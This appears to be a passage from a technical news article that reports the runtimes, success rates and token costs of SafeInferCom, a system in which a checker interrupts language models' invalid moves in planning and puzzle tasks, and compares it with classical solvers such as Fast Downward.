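SafeInferCom took an average of 130 seconds per problem, compared with 132 for a single answer from the 32-billion-parameter model. But the slowest 5 percent of runs took at least 357 seconds, up from 276, because the system kept interrupting them. In VirtualHome, a simulated household, it raised the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20 to 59 percent and more than tripled the number of tokens. Some of the extra tokens achieved nothing, because the models sometimes repeated an error after the checker had described it, such as moving a block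 that still had another on top.

Backtracking can take far more computation when legal moves lead to dead ends. If 30 empty Sudoku cells each have two digits that look possible, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Testing after every digit rules out many of them early, but a wrong digit passes if it doesn't yet conflict with another digit. The system has to keep earlier states so it can return to them, and the checker can't indicate how far back to go.

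An ordinary solver is often the better tool where one exists. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that such a solver can be orders of magnitude more efficient than their framework. Fast Downward, a standard planning program, solved all 500 problems in a set of robot planning problems, while the best combination of model and checker solved 98.4 percent. Pairing a model with a checker makes more sense in a setting like VirtualHome, which has a program to test plans but no ready-made program to find them.
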